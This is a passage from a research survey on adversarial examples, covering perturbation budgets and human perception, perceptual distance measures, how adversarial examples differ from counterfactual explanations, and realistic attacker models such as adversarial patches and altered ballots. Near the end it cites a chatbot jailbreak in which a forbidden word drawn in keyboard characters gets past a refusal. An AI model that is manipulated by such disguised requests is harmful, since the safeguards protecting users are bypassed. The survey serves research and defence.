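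These distances are large by current standards. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that fooling people may be impossible at lower limits. Their experiment shows that a norm limit of this size permits images that mislead people, but it doesn't show that ordinary attacks usually produce them.

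Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned this weakness into an attack in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. An invariance attack changes an image's true label while the model's prediction stays the same. They took an MNIST digit and searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then changed the first image towards the second, within the perturbation limit. Under L0, they grouped the pixels that differed and copied over only some of the groups.

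Forty people labelled the altered digits, which were mixed with unaltered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Budget | Automatic attack | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | not reported |
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

An L∞ budget of 0.4 lets an attacker fade black to 0.4 and white to 0.6, which leaves little of the original digit's contrast. Researchers had nevertheless treated stability at this budget as an achievement. One network came with a proof that it would give at least 87% of test images their original label under any perturbation within the budget. On the 100 automatic examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 examples made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it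 guaranteed that the network would keep the original label even when the perturbation had changed the right one.

Adversarial training made this problem worse. Among the successful automatic examples at 0.3, an ordinary network's labels matched people's on 33%, while those of a network trained with PGD at that budget matched on none. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of budget can solve the problem. They replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size left the bird easy to recognise. A classifier that ignores every change of size 19 will still label the pineapple a goldfinch, while one that ignores only smaller changes may mislabel the image with harmless noise.

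Networks can withstand unusually large perturbations on MNIST, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) also found misleading images on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255. AutoAttack fooled the paper's most robust network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled those altered images and indicated whether they were confident. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

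Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%. The team had separately predicted that the accuracy of networks under attack would level off near 90%, however much computation went into training. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, so those images explain only part of its errors.

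Three team members are a very small sample, and they also mislabelled some of the unaltered versions, so some of these images were hard to begin with. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that perturbations made against robust networks mislead people more than those made against ordinary ones. They did not test whether a smaller perturbation of the same images, which a minimum-norm attack would look for, would have fooled the network without misleading people.

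*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar effect in an informal demonstration. An audience saw two images altered by at most 8/255 and, choosing from a short list of classes, consistently gave the same wrong answer as the network. The note calls this "a remarkable alignment" between the model and human perception, but two images are limited evidence for that claim.

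A larger experiment suggests that robust networks and people still draw the boundaries between classes differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, for each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers favoured different classes. Sixty people then chose between those two classes. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (between 48.6% and 51.3%) on the pictures made with it.

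That average of 50% was guaranteed, because whenever two classifiers disagree and a person has to side with one of them, exactly one classifier matches the person. A better test is how 17 other robust classifiers did on the same pictures, since they had no part in making them. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement among people. The experiment shows that training a network to ignore changes that are small in a norm does not give it human categories. It does not show how often people and networks disagree within a norm budget, because the pictures were not small perturbations of real photographs.

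### Perceptual distances

One remedy is to replace the norm with a measure meant to follow human vision. SSIM is an early example, but it can also rate similar-looking images as far apart and different-looking images as close. Sharif and colleagues found that the horse and its slightly transformed copy scored only 0.36, where 1 means identical. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it scored 0.77.

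Newer measures compare the activity that the two images produce inside a neural network. The best known is LPIPS, and a lower LPIPS score means the images are more alike. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used it to check perturbations with an L∞ budget of 8/255, made against models that answer questions about images. They compared the results with two harmless operations.

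| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Light JPEG recompression | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

Measured by LPIPS, the attack changes an image about as much as the crop does and eleven times as much as the recompression, but it changes the image much less than the crop does when measured by SSIM. These are averages, and some of the individual changes were large. The highest LPIPS for any image was 0.385. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that a minority of the perturbations are perceptible on close inspection, and they do not claim that the attack is invisible.

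Under LPIPS, the "minimal" perturbation is the one that least disturbs the internal activity of a chosen network. This assumes that the network is sensitive to the same changes as people, even when an attacker has designed those changes. Sen and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt this. They measured distances inside Inception V3 for images that people found just noticeably different from the macaw photograph. The median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for a PGD perturbation. PGD had made that perturbation to fool Inception V3 itself, so it naturally had a large effect inside the network. An attacker can also search for an obvious change that barely increases the measured distance. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, point out that all such neural distances are open to adversarial attack.

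Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a perfect distance measure is at least as hard as solving the whole recognition task. If a distance always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone with one labelled example of each class could classify every image correctly by finding the nearest example. An imperfect distance may still be more useful than a norm, but people have to check it against human judgements.

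### Limits that depend on direction and place

Muthukumar and colleagues take a different approach and ask how far a perturbation goes towards changing the true label. They call a direction unsafe at an input x if moving far enough along it leads to an input with a different true label. For an unsafe direction u of length 1, g(x, u) is the distance to the point where the label first changes. The threat of a perturbation δ, which they call its projected displacement, is

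d(x, δ) = the largest value of max(δ·u, 0) / g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u.

Suppose that the only unsafe direction is to the right, where the label changes after a distance of 2. A perturbation of (1, 0) goes halfway, so its threat is 0.5. A perturbation of (1, 7) also has a threat of 0.5, although its L2 length is about seven times as large, because the upward part does not bring it closer to the other class. A perturbation of (−3, 0) moves away from the other class, so its threat is 0. The limit is therefore anisotropic (it varies with direction). It is also local, because each input has its own unsafe directions.

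Under this measure, the minimal perturbation is the one that goes the smallest fraction of the way to another true class. A perturbation that changes the true label has gone at least the whole way in an unsafe direction, so its threat is at least 1. Any limit below 1 therefore excludes all changes to the true label, whereas a limit on a norm can do so only by also excluding large harmless changes. Muthukumar and colleagues applied noise, motion blur and a colour change to a photograph of a rose hip, each with an L∞ size of 240/255. The fruit stayed recognisable in all three cases, but another perturbation of the same L∞ size turned it into a different class. A perturbation with a low threat can still be visible, since anyone would notice blur that strong.

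The guarantee requires knowing the true label of every possible input, which is what the classifier was supposed to learn. In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions by drawing lines from the input to training images of other classes. This assumes that those images represent the unsafe directions well enough, and an attacker might find a direction that the images miss. In tests on ImageNet, the estimated measure was competitive with DreamSim at separating harmless changes from ones that alter the label. DreamSim is a neural distance tuned on human judgements of similarity. The estimated measure needs no extra network, and attackers can easily project a perturbation back into its limit, so Muthukumar and colleagues could adapt AutoAttack to it.

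### Distance in units of measurement error

Some data is not meant for human eyes. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, study networks that sort particle-physics events, such as signals from the IceCube neutrino detector at the South Pole. What matters there is whether an altered reading could plausibly have come from the instrument. They divide the change in each reading by its measurement error σᵢ, then average the squares:

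η = (1/N) × the sum of (change in reading i / σᵢ)².

If two readings each change by 0.1, a norm counts both changes equally. But if their errors are 0.05 and 1, the first change adds 4 to the sum and the second adds only 0.01, so η is about 2. When errors are correlated, a covariance matrix can replace the separate values of σᵢ.

MiniFool minimises η plus a penalty, (score of the original class − target score)², where the target is usually zero. This resembles the penalised search of Szegedy's group, but MiniFool does not repeatedly adjust the weight of the penalty until the label changes. With the default settings, this sum is at most 1 when the data are unchanged, so the attack never accepts an η above 1. The root-mean-square change is therefore at most one measurement error, and the attack fails if changing the label requires more than that.

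A physicist can multiply all of an instrument's errors by a factor s and see at what value of s the label changes. A change at s = 1 or below is a warning, while a label that changes only when s is far above 1 is robust. The "minimal" perturbation is then the one most compatible with the instrument's errors. This interpretation assumes that physicists know those errors and that a perturbation's size indicates how plausible it is. The second assumption is questionable, because random errors rarely combine in the one direction that changes the network's label. A low η means that the changes are small compared with the errors, but chance may still be unlikely to produce them.

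Flek and colleagues also tried the method on MNIST, which has no measured errors. They set each pixel's error in proportion to its brightness, and with s = 0.2 the attack made the network classify a 9 as a 4 with 93% confidence. As s grew, the network's confidence in its original answer fell much faster for about 200 misclassified images than for about 200 correctly classified ones, and the attack corrected the labels of about 80% of the misclassified images. Without real measurement errors, s can still rank answers from fragile to robust, but it has no statistical meaning.

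## Is closeness part of what makes an input adversarial?

Since every distance measure has faults, it is worth asking whether the definition of an adversarial example needs one at all. Published definitions disagree:

- In the DeepFool paper, an adversarial perturbation is the smallest one that changes the model's answer.
- For Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, it is enough that the input lies within a distance ε of the original, changes the model's answer and makes the model wrong.
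- OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) has no distance condition and covers any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed" to cause a mistake.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt OpenAI's definition because they think what matters is that an adversary supplied the input. One of their examples, which only OpenAI's definition covers, is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match by filming a television screen. Filming the screen changes almost every pixel, which may stop a copyright detector from recognising the match, but viewers can still enjoy it.

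The table compares the definitions on several cases. It assumes that all the changes to the handwritten 7 are within ε.

| Input | DeepFool | Freiesleben | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker's smallest change that makes a model misread a 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| A slightly larger change that also works | no | yes | yes |
| A re-filmed boxing match that the detector misses | no | no | yes |
| The smallest change that makes the model answer "9", if the image now really shows a 9 | yes | no | no |
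| Dust on a scanner that makes the model misread a 7 | no | yes | no |
| An attacker's change that turns the 7 into a real 9, while the model still answers "7" | no | no | yes |

(The last column counts only inputs that do cause a mistake. Read literally, OpenAI's wording also covers failed attempts.)

The last row is the invariance attack from the previous section. It falls outside Freiesleben's definition because the model's answer has to change.

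Kurakin and colleagues require both a very slight change and the intention to cause an error. NIST (2024) defined adversarial examples as inputs whose class an attacker can change "with only minimal perturbation". NIST changed this to "often with only minimal perturbation" in its 2025 edition, which makes closeness common but not required. Elsewhere in that edition, however, NIST still describes adversarial examples as similar to the original.

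### A search that can explain or attack

Finding the smallest change that alters a model's answer can also help explain that answer to the person it affects. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that someone refused a loan by an algorithm should be told, for example, that their income was £30,000 and that they would have got the loan with £45,000. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and it describes what philosophers call the closest possible world in which the answer is different. The applicant can use it to understand the decision, contest it or do better next time, without knowing how the model works.

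Suppose a bank's model gives 3 points for every €10,000 of income and 4 for every €10,000 of savings, and an applicant is 5 points short of getting a loan. These are the same weights and gap as in the earlier linear example, so the smallest L2 change that secures the loan is €6,000 more income and €8,000 more savings, and the smallest L1 change is €12,500 more savings alone. A minimum-norm attack on this model would find the same changes.

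Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, quote Wachter and colleagues as calling an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but with two differences. First, the standard attacks use unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many features, while a useful explanation changes only a few. Wachter and colleagues suggested the L1 norm, with each change divided by how much that feature typically varies. If income typically varies by €20,000 and savings by €10,000, the explanation for the applicant above becomes about €16,700 more income. Second, adversarial images do not come from the space of real images, so they do not describe possible worlds.

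Browne and Swift reject both points. Some attacks change only a single pixel, so the change is visible and as sparse as possible, but the result explains nothing. Manipulated images are not impossible either, since people see them all the time, and adversarial images can still fool a model after being printed and photographed.

They argue instead that the difference lies in what the numbers mean. An applicant understands what income is, but the redness of one pixel does not help anyone understand why a model classified an image as a building. A network's hidden units might be more useful for explanations. If one unit responded to hubcaps, an explanation could be that the model would have output "car" had that unit been more active. But researchers have also found units that respond to cats, foxes and cars alike, and others with no recognisable meaning.

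Freiesleben replies that attacks can use meaningful features too. In one of the paper's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has. The number of pets is as easy to understand as income, but the false claim is still an attack. Conversely, some researchers have produced counterfactual explanations for images that seem meaningful. Meaning therefore affects how useful an explanation is, but it doesn't distinguish explanations from attacks.

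### Why error matters

Freiesleben proposes a distinction based on error and closeness. For a model f, an original input x and a distance d, the definitions are:

- An *alternative* is an input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- An *ε-alternative* is an alternative with d(x′, x) < ε.
- A *counterfactual* is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
- A *misclassified* input is one for which f(x′) differs from the true label of x′.
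- An *adversarial* is a misclassified ε-alternative.

A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a form people can understand. An input can be both a counterfactual and an adversarial example if it is the closest alternative, lies within ε of the original input and is misclassified.

The main argument for treating counterfactuals and adversarials as different concepts is that a perfect classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarials. Such a classifier would give the true label to every input that has one. If we started from a picture of a 3 and searched for the closest picture that the classifier labels differently, we might find a 9 that looks much like the 3. The 9 would be a counterfactual, but not an adversarial, because the classifier labels it correctly.

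The argument holds even if the closest alternative is an ambiguous shape between a 3 and a 9, with no true label, because Freiesleben only calls an input misclassified if it has a true label. The argument assumes that an adversarial example must involve an error, but few people would call an input an attack on a classifier if the classifier gave the right answer. It doesn't refute Browne and Swift's mathematical point. One optimisation problem can still produce both kinds of input, because the problem doesn't include the true label.

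The same search usually produces errors on images and sensible advice on loans. Freiesleben explains that the training images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and that images of different classes are usually far apart. The nearest image with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike the training images, and the model's answers on such images are unreliable. Tables of personal data have fewer features with simpler relationships between them, and methods for generating explanations often add constraints that keep the result realistic. Attacks on images thus cause misclassification "more or less by accident". They check that the label has changed but not that the new label is wrong, so some of the altered CIFAR-10 images in the previous section misled people too.

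Loans are a difficult case for a definition based on true labels. Browne and Swift point out that we can check a model's answer about a photograph against the photograph, while a bank's decision itself settles whether the applicant gets the loan. They see no independent truth behind that decision. If they are right, no loan application can be adversarial in Freiesleben's sense, including the one with the invented pets. The true label could instead be whether the applicant would repay, but nobody can observe this for an applicant who exists only as a hypothetical change to someone's data.

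Under the definition, correctness also depends on what the application says, not on the applicant's real circumstances. If an applicant exaggerates her salary, and someone with that salary should get the loan, the model has labelled the application correctly. The application is therefore not adversarial, even though the bank has lent to the wrong person.

### Why closeness matters more to an explanation

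Freiesleben also argues that an explanation, unlike an attack, has to be as close as possible to the original input. Suppose a woman would have got a loan if her salary were €5,000 higher, and her gender makes no difference to the model's decision. She would also have got the loan if her salary were €5,000 higher and she were a man. Both statements are true, but the second wrongly suggests that her gender counted against her. In an attack, a needless change does not stop the attack from working, and a larger change can even help it transfer to other models.

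This argument supports a slightly weaker requirement than the smallest distance. An explanation misleads the woman when it includes a change she could leave out. In the earlier loan example, raising income by €6,000 and savings by €8,000 is not the smallest change under L1, but it includes no needless change, because the bank would refuse the loan if either increase were missing. The smallest distance also doesn't always exclude needless changes. Under L∞, an explanation could add a smaller, irrelevant change without increasing the distance. Closeness therefore prevents misleading explanations only if every added change increases the distance.

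Wachter and colleagues were less strict. They described the smallest change as ideal but recommended giving several different counterfactuals, because the closest one may depend on something the applicant cannot change. Freiesleben distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples more by misclassification than by closeness. A counterfactual that is not quite the closest may still help explain the model's decision, but an input has to be misclassified to count as an attack.

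### When the two methods give the same answer

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when methods for explanations and attacks return the same input. The method of Wachter and colleagues minimises

(f(x + δ) − s)² + λ‖δ‖₂²,

where s is the score to reach and λ is the price of distance. If the score is linear with weights w, the solution is

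δ = (s − f(x)) · w / (‖w‖₂² + λ).

For the applicant who is 5 points short, w = (3, 4) and s = 0. With λ = 1, the method gives increases of about €5,770 in income and €7,690 in savings, which leave the applicant 0.19 points short. As λ approaches zero, these increases approach €6,000 and €8,000, the same as DeepFool's step.

Carlini and Wagner's attack gives the same result with a suitable weight on its penalty. In the version that Pawelczyk and colleagues analyse, that weight is (s − f(x)) / ‖w‖₂², or 0.2 here. (As in the earlier linear example, any larger weight works too.)

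They found a similar match between two methods that use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic data. Both search the model's internal codes for the nearest one that yields an input with a different label. One was designed for explanations and can hold protected features fixed, while the other was designed for attacks. The two methods solve the same problem if they use the same networks and no feature is protected.

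Pawelczyk and colleagues could only bound the difference between methods outside the linear case, so they also compared them experimentally. On an income dataset, they measured whether the methods ranked the changes to each feature in the same order, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For a neural network, Wachter and colleagues' method scored 0.92 against Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.93 against DeepFool. The two methods based on a generative model scored 0.98 against each other. Pairs that combined a gradient method with a generative one scored 0.63 to 0.74, so agreement depended more on the type of search than on whether the methods were designed to explain or to attack.

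The set-up favoured agreement, because every method used the L2 norm and could change every feature. Real explanations usually leave out changes that people cannot make, such as becoming younger. The experiments also compared the altered records only with one another, not with true labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. By Freiesleben's definition, the decision makers are doing so only if the model would be wrong about the altered record, and similarity between methods cannot show whether it would be.

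### What the limit ε does

Freiesleben drops the requirement that the change be minimal but keeps the limit ε. The limit is useful in practice, even though the definition already requires an error, because a tester usually has a true label only for the original input. If the original shows a 7, and every image within ε of it still shows a 7, any other answer for those images must be wrong. A computer can then use the original's label to count errors on thousands of altered images without anyone looking at them.

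The substitution works only while the assumption holds. If ε is too large, the altered image may show something else, as happened with the MNIST digits at an L∞ limit of 0.4. If ε is small enough to prevent this, it excludes attacks that clearly cause errors, such as the re-filmed boxing match. Staying within the limit is therefore useful evidence that the model has made an error, but models can also make errors on inputs outside it.

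Freiesleben lets the attacker's needs determine ε, and accepts that with a large ε even quite dissimilar inputs count as adversarial. A large enough ε would also include ordinary mistakes. For example, if a model mistakes a photograph of a cat for a dog, that photograph would count as an adversarial example for any correctly labelled photograph of a car within distance ε. A definition without a limit on distance therefore needs some other way to tell attacks from ordinary mistakes. OpenAI's definition uses the attacker's intention, but Freiesleben wanted a definition that does not depend on what anyone intends.

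Without ε, testers also need another way to establish the right answer. People can label altered images, and testers can run altered malware to see whether it still does harm. For text, NIST requires that the meaning stay the same. It gives the example of a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word but complies when the word is drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters. The drawing shares almost no text with the word, but NIST puts the distance in meaning between the two requests at zero, so the chatbot should have treated them alike. Closeness in this sense means only that the right answer has not changed.

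Freiesleben suggests using knowledge of causes for the same purpose. If pets have no effect on whether people repay loans, a model isn't justified in changing its decision because an applicant has two more pets, and we can tell this without knowing whether that applicant would have repaid. It is often hard to know what causes what. Freiesleben thinks partial knowledge may often be enough for data such as loan applications, but doubts that causal models are the right way to describe individual pixels.

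## Do real attackers need small changes?

Most papers on defending models assume an attacker who receives an input picked at random and can change it only slightly. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers, many of them presented as contributions to security. Gilmer's team looked for a real attacker who would have to follow such rules and did not find one.

### Five sets of rules

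Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by whether they choose the input they start from, and by what the finished input still has to achieve.

| Rule set | Starting point | Requirement for the finished input | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | Looks the same as the original to a person | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | Still has the same content | A pirated boxing broadcast |
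| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | Seems like a real input to a person | A command hidden in an advertisement for a voice assistant to hear |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | Carries a certain message or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None, as long as it fools the model | Something that unlocks a stolen phone |

The viewers of the pirated match want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with odd cropping or a large border. Someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a person can also make visible changes, as long as the person remains recognisable.

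In the voice-assistant example, the sound has to seem innocent only if someone is listening and the device does not confirm the command aloud. Otherwise the attacker can play any sound that works. Even with a listener present, the attacker could play a short burst of unintelligible noise instead of a slightly altered clean recording. Gilmer and colleagues left open whether people would find the noise or the altered recording more suspicious.

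Spammers and malware authors write their own inputs. A malware author controls the whole file and only needs it to run and do its damage. Two papers on defences nevertheless assumed that malware authors take a randomly chosen malicious file and change a few of its features. Gilmer and colleagues found this assumption implausible. They did not criticise an earlier paper on spam for limiting the number of changes, because it gave a realistic reason for the limit.

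In many of these cases a less noticeable change would help, because the attacker could deny the attack more easily or use it for longer before anyone caught on. But these attackers don't need one, since an attacker who failed to find an invisible change could still use a visible one or start from a different input.

### Easier ways to cause the same error

Papers on small adversarial changes often mention a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. A subtle alteration takes expertise and may fail on the car's actual system. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing stop signs even when there is no attacker.

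A licence plate comes closer to requiring a small change. A driver who wants to avoid tickets from traffic cameras may also want the plate to look normal if the police stop the car for another reason. But people can review the photographs, and anyone who gets a ticket by mistake can challenge it, so a misreading would mostly ensure that a person looks at the picture. The driver would do better to make the plate unreadable to people as well. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that at an entrance where a guard stands next to a face-recognition camera, a good disguise works better than specially made glasses because it fools the guard as well as the camera.

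An attacker may not need to change anything. They can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. This works on any model that misclassifies any of its test images, and many defences against small changes increase those errors. Gilmer and colleagues found people on Twitter who had fooled a hot dog recognition app with objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone.

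Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this argument. He argued that for security, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them on other models. For a given perturbation budget, FGSM produces one altered version of each image. These versions are a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet most of them fool an undefended model. A defender should therefore weigh ordinary errors against errors under attack according to how often attackers are likely to appear.

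Suppose an undefended model gets 4% of ordinary inputs and 100% of attacked inputs wrong, while a defended model gets 10% and 50% wrong. The defence adds 6 errors per 100 ordinary inputs and prevents 50 per 100 attacked ones. It reduces total errors only if attacks make up more than 6/56, or about 11%, of all inputs. For one published defence, this threshold was 7.1%, assuming attackers used the kind of attack in the test.

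### Patches and other visible changes

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues did not try to keep the change small. When they put a printed sticker on a table next to a banana, a network's classification changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. To design the sticker, they pasted it into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and used gradient steps to raise the average log-probability of "toaster". Because the sticker's effect did not depend on any one scene, an attacker could print it without knowing where anyone would use it.

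A patch that has to work everywhere must be fairly large. On another company's recognition app, the sticker worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Brown and colleagues argue that attackers may not mind, because many models process inputs that no person checks, and people who do see the sticker may take it for art. In the *IAP* test described earlier, participants spotted nearly all ordinary patches, but they knew they were looking for alterations. Brown's team also disguised the patch by limiting how far it could differ from a tie-dye pattern, though it still changed the scene a lot.

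Visible changes also defeat models trained to resist small ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained with PGD to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they changed only background pixels that weren't right next to the digit's strokes, its accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a single line at a random angle across each image, which required no knowledge of the network. It took a median of six tries to cause an error. People could still read the digits in both cases.

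In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that norm limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails within such a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules too. If the realistic rules allow every small change, the same perturbation works under both. Resisting small changes is then necessary for security, although the MNIST network shows that it is not enough.

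This reply assumes that the attacker can make the small change. For a pirated broadcast this is easy, since a faint change to every pixel leaves the match watchable. A malware author, however, may find that no working program has the slightly altered features that fooled the detector. The detector would then fail the small-change test even though no one could carry out that attack in practice.

### What it costs to allow any image

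*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no limit on how much an attacker could change an image. Models had to tell birds from bicycles or abstain. An attacker with full access to a model could submit any image, altered or not, and needed only one confident wrong answer to break the defence. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money.

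Without a limit on the size of the change, the organisers could not take the right answer from a nearby labelled image. They planned to show each submission to several people and accept it only if all of them agreed that it clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. Defenders could appeal, and each team could submit at most ten images a day because people had to check them. The task also needed labels that people would agree on for almost any picture, so it had only two classes and excluded ambiguous images. The rules required models to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly, so that they could not simply abstain.

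A small-change test avoids most of this work because the altered image can keep the original's label. Researchers can also compare models under a shared norm and budget, whereas the contest could only show which defences nobody had broken yet.

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. They say Goodfellow and colleagues intended the small-norm test as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 that had not happened. The best defences essentially optimised the test's own measure, and did not seem to protect against other kinds of change.

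Evaluating defences was also difficult. Later attacks showed that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. Gilmer and colleagues count this against the small-change test, but without exact rules it would have been harder to show that the defences had failed. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can properly test a defence's claims until limits on the attacker are stated.

### Evidence from real attacks

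Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. They found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient computations in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined data from a security company's detector, which uses deep learning to recognise phishing web pages. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers found decades-old tricks in a small subset of the others.

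In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector without seeing its internals, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their expertise in the subject. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so using fewer queries may have taken the winners longer. Apruzzese and colleagues think studies should count such human effort among the resources an attack requires. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning they found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's work.

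This evidence has gaps. The phishing pages came from one company, and the sample contained only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it excluded any that made the detector confidently wrong, which is the goal of a maximum-confidence attack. Incident databases contain only attacks that someone has noticed and explained. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

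*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions. Real attackers cannot see the gradients of these systems, operators do not intend outsiders to query them, and the features an attacker would have to change are closely linked. However, the paper cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for the claim that gradient attacks do not occur in practice, so it adds no independent evidence of this.

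Carlini and colleagues see reasons to test models with gradient-based attacks even if no criminal ever uses one. One reason is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, whereas a deliberate search may find it.

Another reason to study small changes is to compare models with people. A model can be more accurate than people on ordinary images and still do no better than guessing after a perturbation that would not mislead even an uninformed person. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that models and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways, though they add that some adversarial examples do seem to fool people who have little time to look. Small changes suit this comparison because they leave the correct answer the same, so a change in the correct answer can't explain the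 model's new one. Gilmer and colleagues don't object to such research, but they ask researchers either to model a realistic attacker or to give a reason other than security for studying small changes.

### Altered ballots

More recent work describes attackers who do have to avoid notice. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who has taken control of a printer that produces ballots for a US election. The attacker adds faint noise to the empty bubble beside one candidate's name so that a machine-learning model reads the bubble as filled in. Voters handle the ballot before the model reads it, so the noise must not make them think someone has already marked it.

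Many voters would have to miss the noise. Suppose 10,000 people vote, with 50% choosing candidate B, 48% choosing candidate A and 2% leaving the race blank, so B leads by 200 votes. If the model always reads the noise in A's bubble as a mark, a B voter's ballot appears to have two marks, and the study assumes that officials discard it. A blank ballot becomes a vote for A, and an A voter's ballot still counts for A. Each altered ballot reduces B's lead by 0.52 votes on average, so about 385 of them would produce a tie.

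To set the budgets, six US election security experts looked at printed examples and decided by majority vote which levels of noise were imperceptible. The resulting budgets were 16/255 under L∞, 20 under L1, 2 under L2 and a single pixel under L0. The L∞ budget is twice the 8/255 usually used for CIFAR-10.

Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 altered bubbles, using four models, six attacks and six noise levels. The table shows each model's accuracy at the experts' budgets, first on the digital images and then on the scanned prints. Half of the bubbles were filled and half blank, so an accuracy of 50% can mean that the model read every bubble as filled.

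| Model | L∞, digital / printed | L1, digital / printed | L2, digital / printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 50% / 58% | 50% / 60% | 50% / 55% |
| VGG-16 | 0% / 100% | 50% / 71% | 0% / 95% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% / 100% | 0% / 97% | 0% / 99% |
| CaiT, a transformer | 50% / 54% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |

With a network that removes printing noise, every model classified at least 97% of unaltered prints correctly. Changing a single pixel under L0 had no effect on any model after printing. Kamal and colleagues call L1 the most effective printed attack on three of the four models, including ResNet-20, but it lowered ResNet-20's accuracy on bubbles only from 97.6% to 97.1%.

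ResNet-20 is also an exception to the rule that a model which fails a small-change test will fail realistic ones. It misclassified every digital example under three norms, but printing made nearly all the perturbations harmless. Against CaiT, the L1 and L2 attacks were about as effective when printed as in digital form.

The ballot attack comes close to the example that Gilmer and colleagues could not find. Officials design the ballot, so the attacker cannot choose a different starting point, and every voter knows what an empty bubble should look like. The altered bubble therefore has to stay close to the original to avoid suspicion. Still, voters do not compare it with a clean copy, so it only has to show no obvious sign of tampering. The threat is hypothetical, because the study did not attack any model that US elections use. Gilmer and colleagues would also ask whether someone who controls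 a ballot printer has an easier way to interfere with an election.

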